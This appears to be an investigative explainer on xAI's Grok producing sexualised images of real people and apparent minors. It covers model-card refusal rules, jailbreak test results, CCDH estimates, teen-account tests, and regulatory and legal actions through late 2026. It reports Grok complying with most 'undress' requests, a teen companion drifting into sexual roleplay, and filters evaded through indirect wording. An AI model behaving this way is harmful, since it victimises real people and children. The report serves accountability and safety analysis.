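A user policy lets the company close an account, but it doesn't stop the model from complying with a request. To prevent that, xAI relied on a refusal rule described in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), a safety document dated a month before the Business Insider article. Grok was to decline requests "demonstrating clear intent" to do serious harm, including child sexual exploitation. xAI explained that a model sees little context and often can't tell malicious intent from curiosity. A separate filter rejected incoming requests for CSAM.

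xAI tested the rule on thousands of harmful requests in six languages and had another model grade the replies. Grok answered almost none of them, and at most about 1% when testers added jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model out of its rules. But xAI had written every request to show clear intent, so the test couldn't reveal how Grok handled ambiguous ones. The card also gives no separate result for child sexual exploitation and no test of image generation.

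In the same document, xAI acknowledged that earlier generations of Grok had shown "a willingness to facilitate serious criminal activity". Tutors may have reviewed conversations with those versions for part of 2025, which would fit the claim that Grok sometimes complied.

The rule has changed little since. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated two days before the article, uses the same wording. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) adds the aim of avoiding "over-refusing sensitive or controversial queries", and xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), which came three months after the scandal over Grok's images, keeps that aim. The safety framework that xAI (2026) adopted on 30 June lists four main risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It doesn't list child sexual abuse, but the list follows a European code on large-scale risks, and the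 company may handle child safety elsewhere.

### A hard line or a narrow ban

Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford made the main objection in Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content*. She said a company without a hard line has "a more complex problem with more gray areas". Fallon McNulty of NCMEC made a similar argument.

A model that refuses all sexual content only has to detect whether a request is sexual. One that allows some of it must also determine whether the person depicted is a child, whether that person is real and what the user intends, often from a few words or one photo. Age is especially difficult, since an invented character has no real age to check and many adults look young. A permissive model's mistakes can also be more serious, because they may create an illegal image, while a strict model's mistakes usually just annoy an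 adult.

The plaintiffs in an August 2026 lawsuit go further, according to CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images*. They argue that indirect wording can get past a filter that looks for clear intent, so a model that can make sexual images will inevitably produce some CSAM. "Inevitably" is a little strong, because a company can also check the finished image before the user sees it. That check still has to estimate age, but it doesn't depend on how the user phrased the request.

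Most sexual content is legal for adults, however, and estimates of Grok's traffic suggest that many of its users want it. A total ban can also block fiction and health questions, and it still leaves unclear cases, such as whether a swimsuit photo counts as sexual. Musk compared his standard to an R-rated film and said that, with adult settings on, Grok would allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans" in the United States.

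A narrow ban could work if xAI refused requests whenever age was in doubt and never made sexual images of real people. Lawyers for the plaintiffs in a March 2026 class action allege that xAI did nearly the opposite. According to Lieff Cabraser, Grok's standing instructions were to assume "good intent" when users used certain words that can refer to minors.

### The images of December 2025 and January 2026

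In December 2025, xAI built its image-editing tools into X. A user could tag Grok under someone else's photo and ask for changes, and the result appeared publicly. Within weeks, people were using the tools to undress women, and sometimes children, in photos.

The most widely quoted figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit. It randomly sampled 20,000 of about 4.6 million images that Grok had generated, according to Silverman (2026) in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*. CCDH estimated that users created and posted about 3 million sexualised images on X in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

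Each sampled image stands for 230, so the second figure implies that CCDH found about 100 such images in its sample. Chance alone could shift that count by about 20 in either direction, which gives a range of roughly 18,000 to 28,000 images. The sampling error for the 3 million total is only about 1%.

CCDH had to judge which images were sexualised and which people looked under 18, and mistakes in those judgements could affect the estimate more than sampling error. "Sexualised" is also much broader than CSAM. Many of the pictures in news reports showed people in bikinis or other revealing clothing, so 23,000 is not a count of illegal images. However, the estimate covers only images posted on X, not anything people made privately in the Grok app.

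The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works to stop child sexual abuse online, found more serious material. On 7 January it said its researchers had seen users of a dark-web forum sharing "criminal imagery", including topless pictures of girls, according to NBC News' *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026). The foundation judged the images unlawful, but the claim that Grok made them is less well supported because it came from the anonymous users who shared them.

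### Tests with teenage accounts

A company that permits adult content also has to know whether the *user* is a child. The US non-profit Common Sense Media tested this between November 2025 and January 2026 with accounts for users aged 13 to 17. It tried the iOS app, the website and Grok's account on X, on free and paid plans, with Kids Mode on and off. In the app, testers gave true ages on some accounts and false ones on others.

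Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the risk "unacceptable". The website didn't check ages, and the app accepted whatever age the user entered. Users who admitted to being under 18 got a restricted version with one companion, a tame red panda called Good Rudi. In long conversations, even Good Rudi began to answer in the voices of adult companions and let teenagers engage in sexual roleplay.

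The testers avoided sophisticated jailbreaks that most teenagers couldn't manage, so ordinary users could have run into the same failures. These results are about children's exposure to sexual content rather than CSAM, but the underlying problem is similar, because Grok's adult features depended on judging age, which xAI had barely tried to do.

### Warnings inside the companies

Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that safety teams at X had repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities that might be illegal. The teams also had trouble finding out whom to contact at xAI.

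xAI's own AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. Its job was to prevent major harms such as cyberweapons, so this isn't a count of everyone working on child safety. Three senior employees with responsibility for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced their departures in early December, the month in which Grok's editing tools came to X.

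From the spring of 2025 onwards, one person who worked on the image generator often saw requests to "undress" someone, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. The estimate is one person's impression and isn't specific to children, but it suggests that many users got such images just by asking.

In August 2025, xAI (2025) described Grok's public presence on X as a safety advantage, because the company could watch how people used it and respond quickly to risks. Two months earlier, a post about Grok's edits of real women's photos had drawn more than 27 million views. Such edits continued and became far more common that winter.

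### Musk's denial and the January restrictions

On 2 January 2026, Grok's account on X posted that "lapses in safeguards" had led to images of minors in minimal clothing, Reuters (2026) reported. The chatbot had written the post, though many people took it as an admission by xAI. A chatbot will readily generate an apology for a fault whether or not anyone at the company has investigated.

Musk, however, wrote on 14 January that he was "not aware of any naked underage images" made by Grok, and added, "Literally zero." He said Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal, though "adversarial hacking" might occasionally cause something unexpected, which the company would fix.

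His denial covers only naked images and only what he knew, so it doesn't contradict CCDH's estimate. It is harder to reconcile with the Internet Watch Foundation's statement a week earlier, unless he hadn't seen it or doubted that Grok had made the images. Hacking is also a poor explanation for what Common Sense Media's testers found, since they used no sophisticated techniques.

xAI tightened access in two steps. Around 9 January it limited image generation to paying subscribers, which critics said amounted to making money from the abuse. On 14 January it said it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and that this applied to all users, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). It also promised to block the creation of such images, on X and in the Grok app, wherever they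 were illegal.

The restrictions were incomplete at first. The Post found that people in the United States could still make such images in the app after the announcement. On 15 January, a day after the announcement, Common Sense Media found it "relatively easy" to get revealing deepfakes from a free account, though xAI may not have finished introducing the changes by then. xAI also began recruiting for its safety team and advertised for a manager to handle requests from police.

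These events support Pfefferkorn's warning, though they don't prove that a narrow ban must fail. xAI tried one with a tiny safety team and after managers had ignored warnings, so it wasn't a fair test. A ban on pornography alone might not have stopped the bikini pictures either. A rule against sexualising any real person's photo would have helped most, and xAI could have adopted it while still allowing explicit stories about invented adults.

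Without that rule, Grok had to estimate the age of everyone in the photos that users wanted sexualised. According to CCDH, it was producing about 190 sexualised images a minute, and roughly one in 130 appeared to show a child. At that volume, even a small error rate results in thousands of such images of children.

### Investigations and lawsuits

Regulators responded within days. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, acted on 12 January, according to Open Terms Archive's *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK*. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reported that California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January. The European Commission opened one later that month. All three cases were open when the Post published its investigation, and their later status is unclear.

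On 23 January, 35 attorneys general of US states and territories called on xAI to delete abusive images, act against the users who had made them and let people on X decide whether Grok could edit their content (Wisconsin Department of Justice, *Letter to xAI*, 2026).

Three victims brought the class action in federal court in California in March 2026. They allege that a man used another company's app, which ran on xAI's technology, to turn their real photos into CSAM, and that he then traded the images online. If so, safeguards in Grok's own app would not have been enough. Jane Doe 4 joined the case in July. Baltimore also sued in March under its consumer protection law, according to Insurance Journal's *Baltimore Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual ‘Deepfakes’* (2026).

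In July, xAI itself sued a South Carolina man, whom police had already arrested, for allegedly using Grok to generate CSAM in breach of its terms. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, described the suit as apparently the first of its kind by an AI company. xAI wants damages and a permanent court order against the man, and argues that he designed his prompts to defeat Grok's safeguards. Six months after Musk's "literally zero" statement, his company was alleging in court that a user had made CSAM with Grok. The same month, Musk challenged a Minnesota law against "nudification" technology on free speech grounds.

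The plaintiffs in the August class action are victims of older abuse whose images have circulated online for years. They allege that xAI trained Grok on those images. They reason that because the terms of service allow xAI to train on whatever people post on X, any CSAM posted there probably went into the training data. They also say that digital fingerprints of known abuse files have turned up in Grok's deepfakes. A match would be good evidence that someone had used or shared an old file, but it wouldn't show that the model had learned from it. The court had not yet tested any of these claims when CyberScoop reported the filing.

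Oregon and Virginia filed the newest cases, on 23 November 2026. Both states had signed the January letter, and Virginia had warned the companies in October that it might sue, according to Free Press Journal's *Virginia & Oregon Sue Elon Musk's Companies* (2026). OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) explains that the states sued under consumer protection laws, so a central claim is that the companies misled the public about how safe Grok was. Virginia's attorney general called the weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature". Oregon wants civil penalties, a permanent injunction and a jury trial. Both cases are at an early stage, and the allegations are unproven.

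None of the published descriptions of these lawsuits mentions the tutors or the Business Insider article. Oregon argues that the companies knew about the problem early, based on xAI's 2025 reports to NCMEC. It also cites a rise in combined monthly reports from xAI and X Corp., from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January. The tutors' accounts could support the same argument, but there is no sign so far that anyone has used them.

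In a statement to Newsweek the same day, the company called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and blamed users who had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It said it had acted promptly when people misused the image generator earlier in the year. Silverman also quotes the company's claim that automated filters check each request before Grok makes an image, then check the image itself.

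The output check would be an important improvement because it could catch an image produced by an innocent-looking prompt. xAI mentioned only input filters for CSAM in its November 2025 model card. The statement doesn't include a date for the new check or its miss rate. Oregon alleges that Grok lacked adequate filtering of both prompts and output, so the company may have to provide those details in court.
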